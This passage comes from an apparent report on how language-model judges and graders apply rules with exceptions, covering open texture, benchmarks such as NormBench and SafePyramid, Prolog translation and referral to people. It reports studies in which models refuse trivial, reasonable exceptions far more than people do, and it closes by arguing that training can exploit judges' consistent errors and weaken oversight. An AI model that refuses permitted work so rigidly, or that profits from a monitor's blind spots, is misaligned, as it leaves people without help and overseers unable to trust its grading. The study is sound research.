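Schauer replies that these examples work only because words have meaning apart from a rule's purpose. The truck is a puzzle because it is a vehicle. If the residents had wanted a memorial bed of poppies, nobody would have thought of the ban. According to Schauer, Fuller found that clear words can lead to a bad result.

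The truck case differs from one in which the rule's words don't determine an answer. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann used "open texture" for the possibility that even a precise word becomes vague when something unexpected turns up. Lawyers often use the term more loosely, for any vague word. J. L. Austin's example of an unexpected case was a bird that meets every known test for being a goldfinch and then explodes. A model judge has no literal answer to give about the bird, but it has one about the truck and may give it with no hint that anything is wrong.

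### What a single answer key hides

People disagree about such cases too. Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, told 272 volunteers about a restaurant owner who banned dogs after one ran around barking, in order to spare customers the nuisance. Each volunteer then judged four of eight visits. These are seven of them:

| What the customer brought | Share who said the rule was broken |
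|---|---|
| Misbehaved dog | 96% |
| Quiet dog, easily mistaken for a toy | 90% |
| Guide dog | 48% |
| Stuffed dog | 44% |
| Robot dog | 27% |
| Cat | 23% |
| Goldfish | 7% |

Whether the thing was a dog predicted these verdicts better than whether it bothered customers, but both mattered. People split about evenly on the guide dog, so a benchmark that accepted only "yes" or only "no" would mark about half of them wrong. A 24-point gap between the highest and lowest marks for the same legal opinion suggests that trained examiners can be just as divided.

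Open cases can also make a poor judge look as good as a careful one. Suppose a test has 100 cases, of which 20 are open, with two defensible answers each, and the answer key lists only one of them. Judge A decides all 80 settled cases correctly and matches the key on half of the open ones. Judge B gets eight settled cases wrong but shares the key-writer's preferences and matches the key on 18 of the open ones. Both score 90%, although only judge B misapplies a rule. Reporting scores for settled and open cases separately would reveal the difference.

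Different models can read the same rule differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a test in which five judge models applied 56 rules with instructions to read them narrowly, instructions to read them broadly, or no instructions on how to read them. In scenarios where the narrow and broad readings gave opposite verdicts, most models without instructions leaned towards the broad reading, but the leaning varied by rule and by model. Replacing one judge model with another may therefore change how a policy is applied, even if its text stays the same.

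When a term in a rule has several legitimate meanings, a model may settle on one without the discussion that people would normally have. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this "ambiguity collapse". A plain yes or no does not show that the model made a choice. In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue for books that depict "sex acts", after a law prohibited such books. A list of flagged titles does not show which books were borderline. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to pick one meaning to be useful, and that people do the same. But courts and committees usually give reasons under their own names, and others can appeal their decisions.

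### Ambiguous provisions in NormBench

NormBench, the benchmark of legal provisions that asks models for a tree of conditions and exceptions, deals with the second kind of open case. Its annotators follow a fixed procedure when two exceptions overlap:

- If both exceptions lead to the same outcome, the annotators join them with "or", and no priority is necessary. A student with both a valid certificate and a bereavement would cause no difficulty.
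- If the text gives the combined case an outcome of its own, that case gets a separate branch.
- If the text contains a cue such as "notwithstanding", the annotators rank the exceptions and record the words that justify the ranking.
- Otherwise they mark the unit as ambiguous.

Chen and colleagues marked 198 units this way, 120 of them because of overlap or precedence. Most of the others have an unclear cross-reference, definition or numerical threshold. They give the total as 8.6%, which is a share of the 2,290 passages. It is 3.6% of the 5,543 units.

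A model may answer that a unit is ambiguous instead of giving a single reading. For the most important cases, Chen and colleagues also published alternative reference trees, each with the wording that supports it. Accepting these alternatives raised the share of ambiguous units with a correct outline of exceptions from 41% to 49%. Some gain was likely, because extra acceptable answers can never lower a score. About one in seven of the outlines previously counted as wrong matched a reading the annotators considered defensible. The rest matched none of the published readings, so ambiguity excuses only a small part of the models' errors.

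The main ranking of models keeps a single reference answer for every unit so that scores are comparable. Chen and colleagues publish no figures on how often models flagged ambiguity or whether they flagged the right units. The benchmark also does not test the interpretation of open-textured terms. A condition such as "reasonable notice" can appear in a tree, but the task does not require deciding whether three days is enough.

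### Exceptions that nobody wrote down

DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, studied the third kind of case, where a policy is clear but following it may seem foolish. They wrote ten scenarios, each with a policy and six versions of a request to depart from it, ranging from trivial to extreme. In December 2024, 303 Americans answered one randomly chosen version of each scenario, so each version had about 50 respondents.

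| Policy | Case | People who made an exception |
|---|---|---|
| A friend wants flour for at most $10 | It costs $10.01 | 92% |
| Stop at a red light | Someone has fainted up ahead and the road is empty | 83% |
| Same-day food stamps for incomes up to $150 a month | The family earns $151 | 79% |
| Returned shirts must be in their original condition | The shirt arrived torn | 73% |
| Pizza delivery within 10 miles | The customer lives 10.01 miles away | 60% |
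| Pizza delivery within 10 miles | The customer lives 25 miles away | 9% |

The researchers gave the same 60 versions to 13 models from 2025 or earlier, including o1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For many versions, the models refused almost every time. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 versions, Claude models in 58, Llama models in 55 and Gemini models in 48. The size of the departure affected the models' responses much less than people's, and the models were often as likely to refuse at a cent over the limit as at $15.

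Asking models to reason from an ethical theory barely helped. GPT-4o refused to buy the $10.01 flour under all three theories the researchers tried. It gave the reason that the friend might be upset when it was told to weigh consequences, cited the instruction when told to follow duties, and cited trustworthiness when told to consider virtues. Prompting GPT-4o-mini to work through the policy and the exception step by step narrowed the average gap between its refusal rates and people's only from 45 to 41 percentage points.

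Training on people's answers had a larger effect. The table shows the average distance from people's refusal rates, in percentage points.

| Version of the model | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Trained on yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Trained on answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Trained on explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

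DiSorbo and colleagues conclude that models need to learn how people decide, and not only what they decide. The GPT-4o results support this, especially as that model learned from only 50 explanations per scenario, compared with 303 yes-or-no answers. However, OpenAI's platform rejected the training data for about half the scenarios, so the GPT-4o figures cover fewer situations. Gemini did slightly better with the plain answers, which does not support the conclusion. More surprisingly, the trained models also improved on unfamiliar scenarios. Their refusals followed the severity of the departure much as people's did, so they had not simply become more lenient.

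These distances are hard to interpret, though. The researchers ran most of the unmodified models at temperature 0, so the answers barely varied, and compared them with the answers of people who disagreed with one another. For the customer 10.01 miles away, a model that always sided with the majority would still be 40 points from the human rate. The trained models ran with more randomness, which by itself can bring a refusal rate closer to that of a divided public. At temperature 0 their answers also became all-or-nothing, although they still refused less than the unmodified models. The flour and food stamp cases are better evidence of rigidity, because the models opposed a large majority of people in both.

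Some scenarios do not clearly require an unwritten exception. A shirt that arrived torn and is returned torn is arguably in its original condition, so a customer-service agent could accept it under the policy as written. Two other versions of the same scenario involve shirts that arrived "folded" and "rumpled". Some of the models' refusals may therefore be poor readings of "original condition", which is an open-textured term.

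Other experiments suggest that models do take a rule's purpose into account. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, asked people and models whether someone had broken a rule, in cases that violated its wording, its purpose, both or neither. In one experiment with four small models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the models' average ratings had a median correlation of about 0.91 with people's. An earlier group of models showed the same pattern on stories written after their training, so memory of published examples cannot explain it.

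The two studies are more compatible than they appear. A model can respond to a rule's purpose overall and still follow its wording when the two conflict. Claude 3 Opus, an older model, found a violation in at least 89% of cases that broke only the rule's text and in at most 24% of those that broke only its purpose. The studies' questions also differ. Someone can agree that $10.01 breaks the $10 limit and still buy the flour. A model judge that has to report violations would be right to report this one, but an assistant doing the shopping might be wrong not to buy the flour. Anyone who asks a judge for a single verdict should specify whether it concerns the breach or what to do about it.

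### The letter and the purpose

The argument for following the letter of a rule is that people who disagree about what is fair can often agree on a text, and if judges apply it as written, everyone knows what to expect. Struchiner and colleagues set out this argument, along with Schauer's claim that judges who keep to the wording may make fewer mistakes overall than judges who look for the best outcome each time, because finding the best outcome is so much harder. Schauer accepts some bad results to avoid letting every judge or police officer rewrite a rule to suit their own, possibly mistaken, idea of what is best.

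Literal verdicts have a further advantage when the judge is a model, because a reviewer can audit them against the rule's text and the facts. Two students who hand in equally late essays also lose the same marks, even if one writes a more moving email.

The most serious problem for this view is that people do not always expect literal verdicts, so applying the words literally can make a judge less predictable. If 92% of people would pay the extra cent, a shopper who refuses will surprise the friend. The argument from equal treatment has a similar weakness, since a literal judge treats the dozing passenger exactly like someone who has moved into the station. And in the penumbra, where the rule has no literal answer, a judge that claims only to apply the words has made a choice without defending it.

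The case for reading rules by their purpose rests on examples where the literal reading gives a result that almost nobody would defend. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a New York court had to decide whether Elmer Palmer could inherit from the grandfather he had killed. Majority and dissent agreed that the statute's words gave him the property, but the majority refused to let him have it. In an older case, the US Supreme Court held that a ban on obstructing the mail did not cover an officer who arrested a mail carrier. The jurist Samuel Pufendorf gave a much older example, in which a surgeon performs an emergency operation in a street where the law forbids drawing blood.

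A rule seldom states its purpose, and it may have several. A silent electric cart would be allowed under a vehicle ban meant to protect quiet, but might not be under one meant to protect pedestrians. A judge free to choose the purpose can often reach the verdict it prefers. As GPT-4o's three justifications for not buying flour showed, a well-phrased appeal to a principle does not mean that the principle determined the decision. Purpose can also count against people who followed a rule's wording, like Fuller's man with the pillow, who never slept. In one experiment by Nunes and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro found a breach in nearly half the cases that violated only a rule's purpose, such as a customer bringing a naughty pet monkey into a restaurant that bans dogs.

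Neither approach suits every judge. There is more reason to follow a rule's wording when the people being judged have an incentive to argue for exceptions, as users trying to get past a guard model do, or when one exception would set a precedent for many later cases. DiSorbo and colleagues accept that rigidity may be preferable when exceptions have serious legal consequences. The case for following the rule's purpose is stronger when a mistake would do little harm and the customer would otherwise suffer from a silly result. An operator can also let the judge use purpose to excuse conduct but never to condemn it, which would spare the surgeon without fining the man with the pillow. If a rule already lists six exceptions, a seventh is harder to justify, unless its writers could not have foreseen the case.

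### Referring the case to a person

A judge can report that a rule leaves the case open instead of choosing between the rule's letter and its purpose. Chen and colleagues recommend that when the text of a legal provision does not determine an answer, a system should flag the ambiguity or pass the case on. A useful report would name the unclear clause and give the verdict under each reading. For the memorial, a park official could decide quickly from a report that the truck is a vehicle, that the ban as written covers it, and that a truck on a pedestal threatens neither quiet nor safety.

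Abstention can raise accuracy on the remaining cases only if the judge abstains on the right ones, which is difficult because models seem to show less doubt than people do. In the study by Nunes and colleagues, people's ratings of the same case on a seven-point scale had an average standard deviation of 1.16. For GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus it was under 0.6, even after the researchers had tuned each model's randomness to resemble human variation. Running a judge ten times and referring the cases where its verdicts differ would therefore miss many that divide people. It might be better to have the judge decide each case twice, under a narrow and then a broad reading of the rules, and refer it if the verdicts differ.

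Referral has drawbacks. An insurer that receives 10,000 claims a month and refers 5% of them needs people to decide 500, and hurried staff may approve whatever reading the model lists first. A human decision also doesn't make the rule any clearer, since two park officials could disagree about the truck just as two models could. But referral adds someone who can give reasons and answer for them, the safeguard that Gur-Arieh and colleagues find missing when a model settles the meaning alone.

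The official's decision can also be written into the rule, so that the next judge doesn't face the same question. According to Schauer, Hart would have expected a common-law judge to do this with Fuller's truck, changing the ban to "no vehicles in the park except for war memorials", or something similar. That settles the case of the truck, but the new exception will probably need an exception of its own if someone later proposes to drive the memorial through the park every Armistice Day.

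## Methods that raise accuracy

Adding an exception to a rule can settle the truck case, but a clearer rule does not help a judge that misapplies the clauses it already has. Applying a rule takes several steps, and a method that improves one step, such as finding the clauses, can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

### Judging one rule at a time

In the main test in *SafePyramid*, a judge reads a conversation and a whole policy, then lists the rules that the chatbot broke. In a second version, the judge sees one rule at a time, with the clauses relevant to it, and decides only whether the chatbot broke that rule. A program then combines the answers into a list. The table shows how often the list was entirely right.

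| Model | Method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditional rules | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | whole policy | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | one rule at a time | 37.5% | 28.4% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
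| GPT-5.5 | one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |

On the benchmark's more lenient score, which allows a few errors per list, the larger guard model's average over the three kinds of policy rose from 23.6% to 52.4%. That is close to the 54.2% GPT-5.5 scored when given whole policies. The guard model can evidently apply many exceptions if they appear next to the rule they modify.

GPT-5.5's average on the softer score rose only slightly, from 54.2% to 55.5%, because it did much better on policies with exceptions but somewhat worse on independent rules. Independent rules have no related clauses to gather, so splitting the policy only removes context. For example, a judge that sees two neighbouring rules on data retention may find it easier to tell which one a remark breaks. GPT-5.5 also refused fewer conversations in the second version (2.1% instead of 7.9%), so the two scores cover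 slightly different cases, but this could explain only a few points of the difference.

The gain depends on someone gathering the related clauses in advance. That is easy in *SafePyramid*, where each exception gives the number of the rule it switches off. In a student handbook, someone would first have to notice that the bereavement clause in the welfare chapter modifies the late-essay rule. With this method, whoever prepares the policy finds and attaches the clauses once, so the judge doesn't have to search the whole text for them in every conversation.

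Judging each rule separately also takes more computation, since a 29-rule policy needs 29 calls and the judge rereads the conversation in each. The method suits only judges that rarely raise false alarms. In Cisneros-Velarde's test of requests to a technology company, asking separate questions lowered accuracy.

### Separate calls for separate criteria

Graders with rubrics can likewise send the judge all the criteria at once or make a separate call for each. Peng and colleagues compared the two approaches on a fifth of RuVerBench, using six models. On research reports, putting several criteria in one call had small, mixed effects. On the much longer transcripts of coding work, every model lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. Peng and colleagues attribute this loss to the judge having to search a long transcript for scattered evidence on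 several criteria at once.

Batching also saves many tokens on long transcripts. To judge ten criteria separately on an average transcript of 49,400 tokens, a model must read about 494,000 tokens, compared with about 99,000 in two calls of five criteria each. A grader on a limited budget could batch criteria for short essays and judge them one at a time for long files.

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested an edited rubric that combined separate calls with three scored examples (a weak, a middling and a strong one) and any available background. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, both from 2024, graded student essays on three tasks and chatbot answers to written instructions, all of which already had human scores. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is roughly the share of pairs that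 two graders put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table shows some of the results.

| Judge | What it graded | All criteria in one call | Separate calls | Separate calls, examples and context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Essay task 1, word choice | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | Essay task 6, content | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
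| Llama 3.1 70B | Essay task 1, word choice | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Essay task 6, content | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

Separate calls made the biggest difference for the instructions, where each criterion was a yes-or-no question. When the judges answered all the questions in one call, they leaned heavily towards "yes". Once the calls were separate, adding examples and context helped very little, probably because the examples answered different questions from the ones being graded. On the essays, where the examples came from the same task, GPT-4o agreed better with people on all 13 criteria under the edited rubric. Llama benefited less reliably, and on three of the five criteria for the first essay task, the examples and context significantly lowered its agreement compared with separate calls alone.

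Breaking an overall mark into several criteria did not always help either. It tended to raise GPT-4o's agreement with people on the first essay task, whose original rubric requires the grader to weigh many connected qualities at once. On the other two tasks, which have simpler rubrics, GPT-4o's overall marks usually agreed with human marks at least as well as its marks for separate criteria did when it judged those criteria in one call. This comparison is rough because different people gave the overall and single-criterion marks, using rubrics that covered slightly different qualities.

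All these figures measure agreement with human raters, so they would also rise if the judge learned a rater's bad habit from an example. Still, a scored example shows how the raters interpreted an unclear criterion, which the editor in Han and Kim's experiment could not have known. For the late-essay rule, a useful set of examples would include a late certificate, because a judge that ignores the counter-exception can still match any number of examples in which the certificate was on time.

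Worked examples can also lower accuracy sharply. Simpson and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on a LegalBench task that involves deciding whether a contract clause contains a promise not to sue. Given the benchmark's standard prompt, which includes a few worked examples, the model answered "yes" for almost every clause and got 83 of 154 right. When the prompt contained only the rule, the clause and the question, it got 143 right.

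### Prompts that name the error

A simpler method is to write a prompt that counters the judge's usual error. Peng and colleagues tested a strict prompt, which requires a criterion to be met explicitly and completely, and a flexible one, which accepts equivalent wording. On coding transcripts, the strict prompt raised balanced accuracy by 11.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 8.5 for gpt-oss-120b, but lowered it by 9.2 for Kimi K2.6. These models made different errors to begin with. A strict prompt helps a judge that passes work on partial evidence, but leads one that already invents requirements to invent more.

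The exact sizes of these changes are unreliable. Tool use makes up a quarter of the overall score, but if the sample resembles the whole benchmark, it contains only about three failed criteria on tool use. One more mistake on those three would lower the score by about four points.

Simpson and colleagues tried naming a specific error in applying rules in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 had wrongly rejected seven spacecraft applicants in March 2026. In the prompt, they told it to evaluate each exemption independently and warned it about chains of exceptions.

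| Prompt | Wrongly rejected | Wrongly approved | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7 | 0 | 61 of 68 |
| Naming the error | 4 | 20 | 44 of 68 |

The warning was accurate and reduced the error it described. But the model also began to approve applicants with 499 flight hours where the rule requires 500, applicants with expired medical certificates, and older applicants on orbital missions, for whom the statute revokes the age exemption. It seems to have become more generous overall instead of reading the exemptions more precisely. A second run had the same totals, although the set of applicants that failed differed slightly. GPT-5.4, which had made no mistakes with the ordinary prompt, made one with the new prompt.

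This result is weak evidence that prompts cannot fix errors with exceptions. It comes from a single prompt, tested mainly on a model whose original errors had almost disappeared by April, and the paper's authors sell an alternative to prompting. They planned to compare three other kinds of prompt but had not done so by July. The result is stronger evidence that a new prompt needs testing on cases it was not meant to help. Errors fell from seven to four among the seven applicants the prompt was meant to help, but it caused 20 new errors among the others. A department that reminds its judge about bereavement would likewise need to check students who have no excuse.

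### More reasoning and better tools

With more reasoning, a model can revise its first verdict when another clause changes it. In *SafePyramid*, raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to the highest setting improved its softer score by 5.5 points on policies with exceptions and by 14.5 points under the invented frameworks. It made little difference on independent rules, which a judge can settle with one comparison. For a rule with an exception, the judge has to check the exception and then go back to the rule.

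Tools help in the same places. The researchers ran two models inside Codex and Claude Code, software that lets a model work on a task in several steps and check its intermediate results. They used 300 conversations for each kind of policy. These are the shares of lists that were entirely right:

| Model | Tools | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditional rules | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
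| GPT-5.4 | none | 60.5% | 32.8% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 60.0% | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Claude Code | 59.3% | 38.7% | 18.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | none | 58.3% | 33.3% | 19.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 58.6% | 41.1% | 20.4% |

With 300 conversations, a gain of three or four points could be due to chance, but all three set-ups improved on both kinds of interacting rules, and none improved by more than a fraction of a point on independent rules. Exact match also understates the improvement under the invented frameworks, where Claude Opus 4.7's share of perfect lists rose by only one point but the share of rules on which its list differed from the correct one fell from 36% to 26%.

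Extra reasoning effort is less useful when the judge starts from the wrong premise. For example, a longer tax calculation will still give the wrong bill if it uses the wrong filing status. Dou and colleagues found that extra effort did not consistently raise scores on the hard legal tasks in DeonticBench, where models had often chosen the wrong rule or misrecorded a fact.

Both methods cost money, and an expensive model is not always the best way to spend it. In *SafePyramid*, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 came within about two points of GPT-5.5's average softer score at a much lower cost. An operator could spend the savings on gathering the clauses for each rule, which helped with exceptions more than the tools did.

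### Repeated votes

A judge may also give different answers to the same question, which taking a majority vote over several runs can address. Peng and colleagues found that majority voting raised accuracy in both parts of their benchmark, more on coding transcripts than on research reports. Accuracy changed little after the first three to five votes.

Suppose a judge decides 100 criteria. On every run, it gets the same 70 right and the same 10 wrong, and it has a 70% chance of getting each of the other 20 right.

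| Votes per criterion | Expected number correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0 |
| 3 | 85.7 |
| 5 | 86.7 |
| unlimited | 90.0 |

Voting can correct errors only on the 20 unstable criteria, so the number of correct answers can never exceed 90. Taking three votes triples the number of runs and adds fewer than two correct answers. If the judge were right only 40% of the time on the unstable criteria, voting would make the results worse, because the majority would be wrong more often than a single run.

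A judge that misreads a clause often misreads it every time, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in the seven spacecraft scenarios. Combining votes from repeated runs therefore helps with borderline facts, such as whether a long transcript contains a certain repair, but does little when the judge ignores an exception in the rule.

### Translating the rule into a program

Once the facts are settled, ordinary software can combine them without error. Lawyers and computer scientists used this approach long before language models. Simpson and colleagues recount that in 1986 Sergot, Sadri, Kowalski and colleagues published a translation of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, a programming language that derives conclusions from facts and rules. Others later did the same for Canadian income tax.

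The late-essay rule takes three lines of Prolog:

```
deduct_ten :- late, \+ excused.
excused    :- certificate, \+ filed_late.
excused    :- bereavement.
```

The sign `:-` means "if", the comma means "and", and `\+` means "it cannot be shown that". The first line deducts ten marks if the essay was late and it cannot be shown that the student has an excuse. Each of the other two lines gives a sufficient excuse. Prolog tries both, so it still checks for a bereavement when the certificate condition fails. Some language models miss one exemption because another, independent one failed.

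The sign `\+` also determines what Prolog does when a fact is missing. If the file does not mention a bereavement, Prolog cannot prove that there was one and deducts the marks, as the tutor would. But if a language model overlooks the sentence about a funeral in the student's emails, Prolog has no record of the bereavement and deducts the marks without any sign of the mistake.

A translator can also get the rule itself wrong. Suppose the last line reads:

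```
excused    :- certificate, bereavement.
```

Now a bereavement excuses only students who also have a certificate. The program is still right in 11 of the 12 possible cases, but it takes ten marks from every bereaved student without a certificate until someone changes the line. Simpson and colleagues concede that their own engine turns badly written rules into "incorrect but deterministic results". A tutor can see the faulty line and correct it once for everyone, which is an advantage over a model's misreading. To catch such faults, their system runs each set of rules on test cases written by experts before anyone uses it, and again after every change. The tests will catch this fault only if they include a bereaved student without a certificate.

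### Who writes the translation

Translating by hand is slow, so researchers have tested whether language models can do it. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, from August 2025, used the 100 tax bills in SARA. Models either calculated the tax directly, translated both the statute and the case into Prolog, or translated only the facts of the case and used statutes that people had already translated. In the third method, they also saw the translations of the five most similar cases. If a program failed to run within ten seconds, the researchers counted the question as unanswered. The table gives the number of bills that were right, wrong and unanswered.

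| Model | Direct answer | Program for statute and case | Facts only, hand-translated statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 / 0 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 86 / 9 / 5 |
| o3 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 81 / 13 / 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 / 0 | 39 / 31 / 30 | 87 / 8 / 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 / 26 / 0 | 38 / 10 / 52 | 40 / 16 / 44 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22 / 78 / 0 | 11 / 43 / 46 | 78 / 18 / 4 |

Writing the whole program helped o3 but reduced the number of correct answers from the other four models. Much of the loss came from programs that did not run. GPT-5 was right on 80% of the bills for which its program gave an answer, only slightly better than its 76% without a program.

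Hand-translated statutes made a much larger difference. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, which do not reason at length before answering, became nearly as accurate as GPT-5. They only had to record the facts in a set format, without following references between sections or combining the results. DeepSeek-R1 did worse than when it answered directly, mainly because many of its programs failed. The researchers suggest that long reasoning can interfere with the simpler task of imitating an example.

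These gains may be smaller in practice. The five examples came from the same dataset as the test cases, and few tax offices have such close precedents already in Prolog. Unaided models have also improved. GPT-5.1 scored 82% in the study by Kordjamshidi and colleagues, close to what GPT-5 achieved here with the hand-translated statutes.

Dou and colleagues compared direct answers with programs on their hard subsets, where the models had to translate the rules into code themselves. The scores are accuracy for tax owed and baggage fees, and macro F1 for the other tasks.

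| Subject | Model | Direct answer | Program | Program, with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage fees | o3 | 37.8 | 18.5 | 90.8 |
| Baggage fees | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 85.8 |
| Tax owed | GPT-5.1 | 15.9 | 44.0 | 33.1 |
| Tax owed | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.2 | 21.9 | 21.6 |
| Tax, true or false | GPT-5.1 | 54.0 | 20.2 | 28.7 |
| Tax, true or false | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0 | 43.9 | 28.7 |
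| Housing law | GPT-5.1 | 18.4 | 41.2 | 46.8 |

The comparison is biased against programs because tasks were marked as potentially hard when a program failed on them. This makes the results on baggage fees more striking. All the baggage problems use the same fee rules, so a worked example probably gives the model most of the translation it needs, including how to find the cheapest arrangement of bags. Without examples, the models had to work this out themselves and mostly failed.

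The tax code is also the same in every case, yet examples did not help these models there. Each case depends on different sections, so a program for one may contain little that another needs. On the true-or-false questions, programs did much worse than direct answers. The biased selection must explain some of the difference, but these questions also often depend on one provision, so there is little to combine, and translating into Prolog adds chances for error. In housing law, scores stayed below chance even with programs, since a program applies a wrongly chosen rule in the same way as the right one.

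Simpson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested their engine on nine LegalBench tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted the facts from each text, and the engine combined them under rules that a model had translated beforehand. On the hearsay task, whose rule has several conditions, this method got 45 of 47 cases right, compared with 35 for Sonnet alone and 40 for GPT-5.4. On six tasks drawn at random, most of which involve a single clause, its lead over the two Claude models was small enough to be due to chance. The hearsay result probably overstates the engine's advantage, because the researchers had refined its instructions using the same test cases, while the unaided models got LegalBench's standard prompts.

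### Writing out the exceptions first

The trees that Chen and colleagues designed for NormBench let a reader check a translation before using it. In the faulty Prolog program, the condition for bereavement is in the wrong place, but the program looks complete. In a tree, each condition points to words in the provision, so a reader can compare "certificate, bereavement" with the sentence "Bereavement always excuses lateness" and see that the certificate does not belong there.

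Models recovered more exceptions when asked to produce such a tree before other output. When Chen and colleagues used the trees to decide cases, the gains came mostly in cases where an exception affected the outcome. Results for overall accuracy were mixed, because the extra structure could interfere with simple cases and a badly drawn tree could mislead the judge. Automatic checks can detect an exception that appears in only one of its two places in the tree, but not one that the model overlooked entirely.

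An operator could apply this result by having the model write out the structure only for rules with words such as "unless" or "except". Someone would still need to check long policies for exceptions without such words, like the bereavement clause.

### Training on rules and programs

Training can make a model better at a particular kind of translation. Dou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, on DeonticBench tasks outside the hard subsets. They trained it first on example programs, then on comparisons between better and worse programs, and finally with rewards for its own attempts.

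| Subject | Program with examples, before | Program with examples, after | Direct answer, before | Direct answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage fees | 15.9 | 60.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Tax owed | 1.3 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| Tax, true or false | 29.1 | 54.0 | 62.8 | 59.2 |
| Immigration appeals | 10.3 | 46.4 | 36.1 | 54.2 |
| Housing law | 35.1 | 43.0 | 24.3 | 28.5 |

Most of the improvement on baggage fees came from the first stage, which alone raised the score to 53.5. The model still could not calculate the fees without a program, so it seems to have learned to write a certain kind of program rather than to apply the rules in general. The training and test problems share the same fee rules, so the experiment does not show whether the skill would carry over to another airline's rules.

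Training raised the score on immigration appeals only to 46.4, about what guessing would achieve. The untrained model scored so low that it must often have produced programs that did not run. Training barely helped with the tax bills, which require the model to find and connect many provisions. DiSorbo and colleagues had more success with training, but they were teaching models to judge when to relax a rule.

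### Holding back uncertain answers

A judge can also reduce its errors by declining to answer. A program that fails to run does this by accident, because it gives no verdict. The tax study also tested a deliberate method, in which a model solves each case twice and the system refers the case to a person unless the two answers match.

| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | Referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
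| GPT-5 | one direct answer | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | two direct answers that agree | 73 | 9 | 18 |
| o3 | one direct answer | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| o3 | two direct answers that agree | 41 | 17 | 42 |
| o3 | direct answer and its own program agree | 52 | 10 | 38 |
| GPT-4.1 | direct answer and program with hand-translated statutes agree | 47 | 0 | 53 |

For GPT-5, checking against a second direct answer removed 15 of the 24 errors and only three correct answers. Unlike a majority vote, this check doesn't require the system to choose between conflicting answers. It still misses any mistake that the model makes twice. Checking against a different method can catch some of these, as it did for o3. A direct answer and a program are less likely to go wrong in the same way, so their agreement is stronger evidence that the answer is correct. GPT-4.1 made no errors when its two methods agreed, but it left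 more than half the cases to a person.

Referral is worthwhile when the probability of an error times its average cost exceeds the cost of a referral. The researchers set the cost of a referral at $270, the average that Americans spend on filing their taxes. An overpayment costs the taxpayer the excess. An underpayment costs a fifth of the missing amount if that amount exceeds both $5,000 and a tenth of the true tax, and nothing otherwise.

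By this measure, the cheapest method was a single program from GPT-5 with the hand-translated statutes, which cost an average of $15.78 per return. Requiring two such programs to agree reduced the errors from nine to six but raised the average cost to $29.28. Errors account for $2.28 of both averages, because the three wrong answers that the check caught cost nothing under the formula. The rest is the cost of referrals, which rose from $13.50 to $27.00 per return because the check added five referrals at $270 each.

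The estimate ignores the money the government loses through small underpayments and the distress of someone who later receives a corrected bill. If those errors had been given more weight, the second program might have been worth it. A department that wants its judge to refer doubtful essays to a tutor would likewise have to decide how many minutes of the tutor's time it would spend to prevent one wrong deduction.

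## What misapplied rules mean for automated oversight

A grader that accepts late certificates is unfair to some students in one department, but the same kind of mistake can spread much further when a judge's verdicts help shape another AI system. Developers use model judges at several stages. A judge may grade a model's answers against a specification or constitution, the developer's description of how its models should behave. Its rubric scores may serve as training rewards. Once the model works as an agent, sending emails and editing files on its own, a monitor may check those actions against a company's policy.

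One can put the resulting worry as an argument with four premises:

1. Oversight of AI depends on judges that apply written criteria.
2. The criteria contain exceptions and priorities.
3. Judges misapply some of these clauses consistently.
4. Training and selection favour outputs that benefit from the judges' errors.

If all four are true, oversight is weakest where clauses interact.

Some oversight doesn't use written criteria. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find unknown faults from users' responses in real conversations, which could reveal problems that no rule covers. But a monitor can hardly enforce an unwritten company policy, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the company's specification as a target for training and evaluation.

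### Precedence in OpenAI's Model Spec

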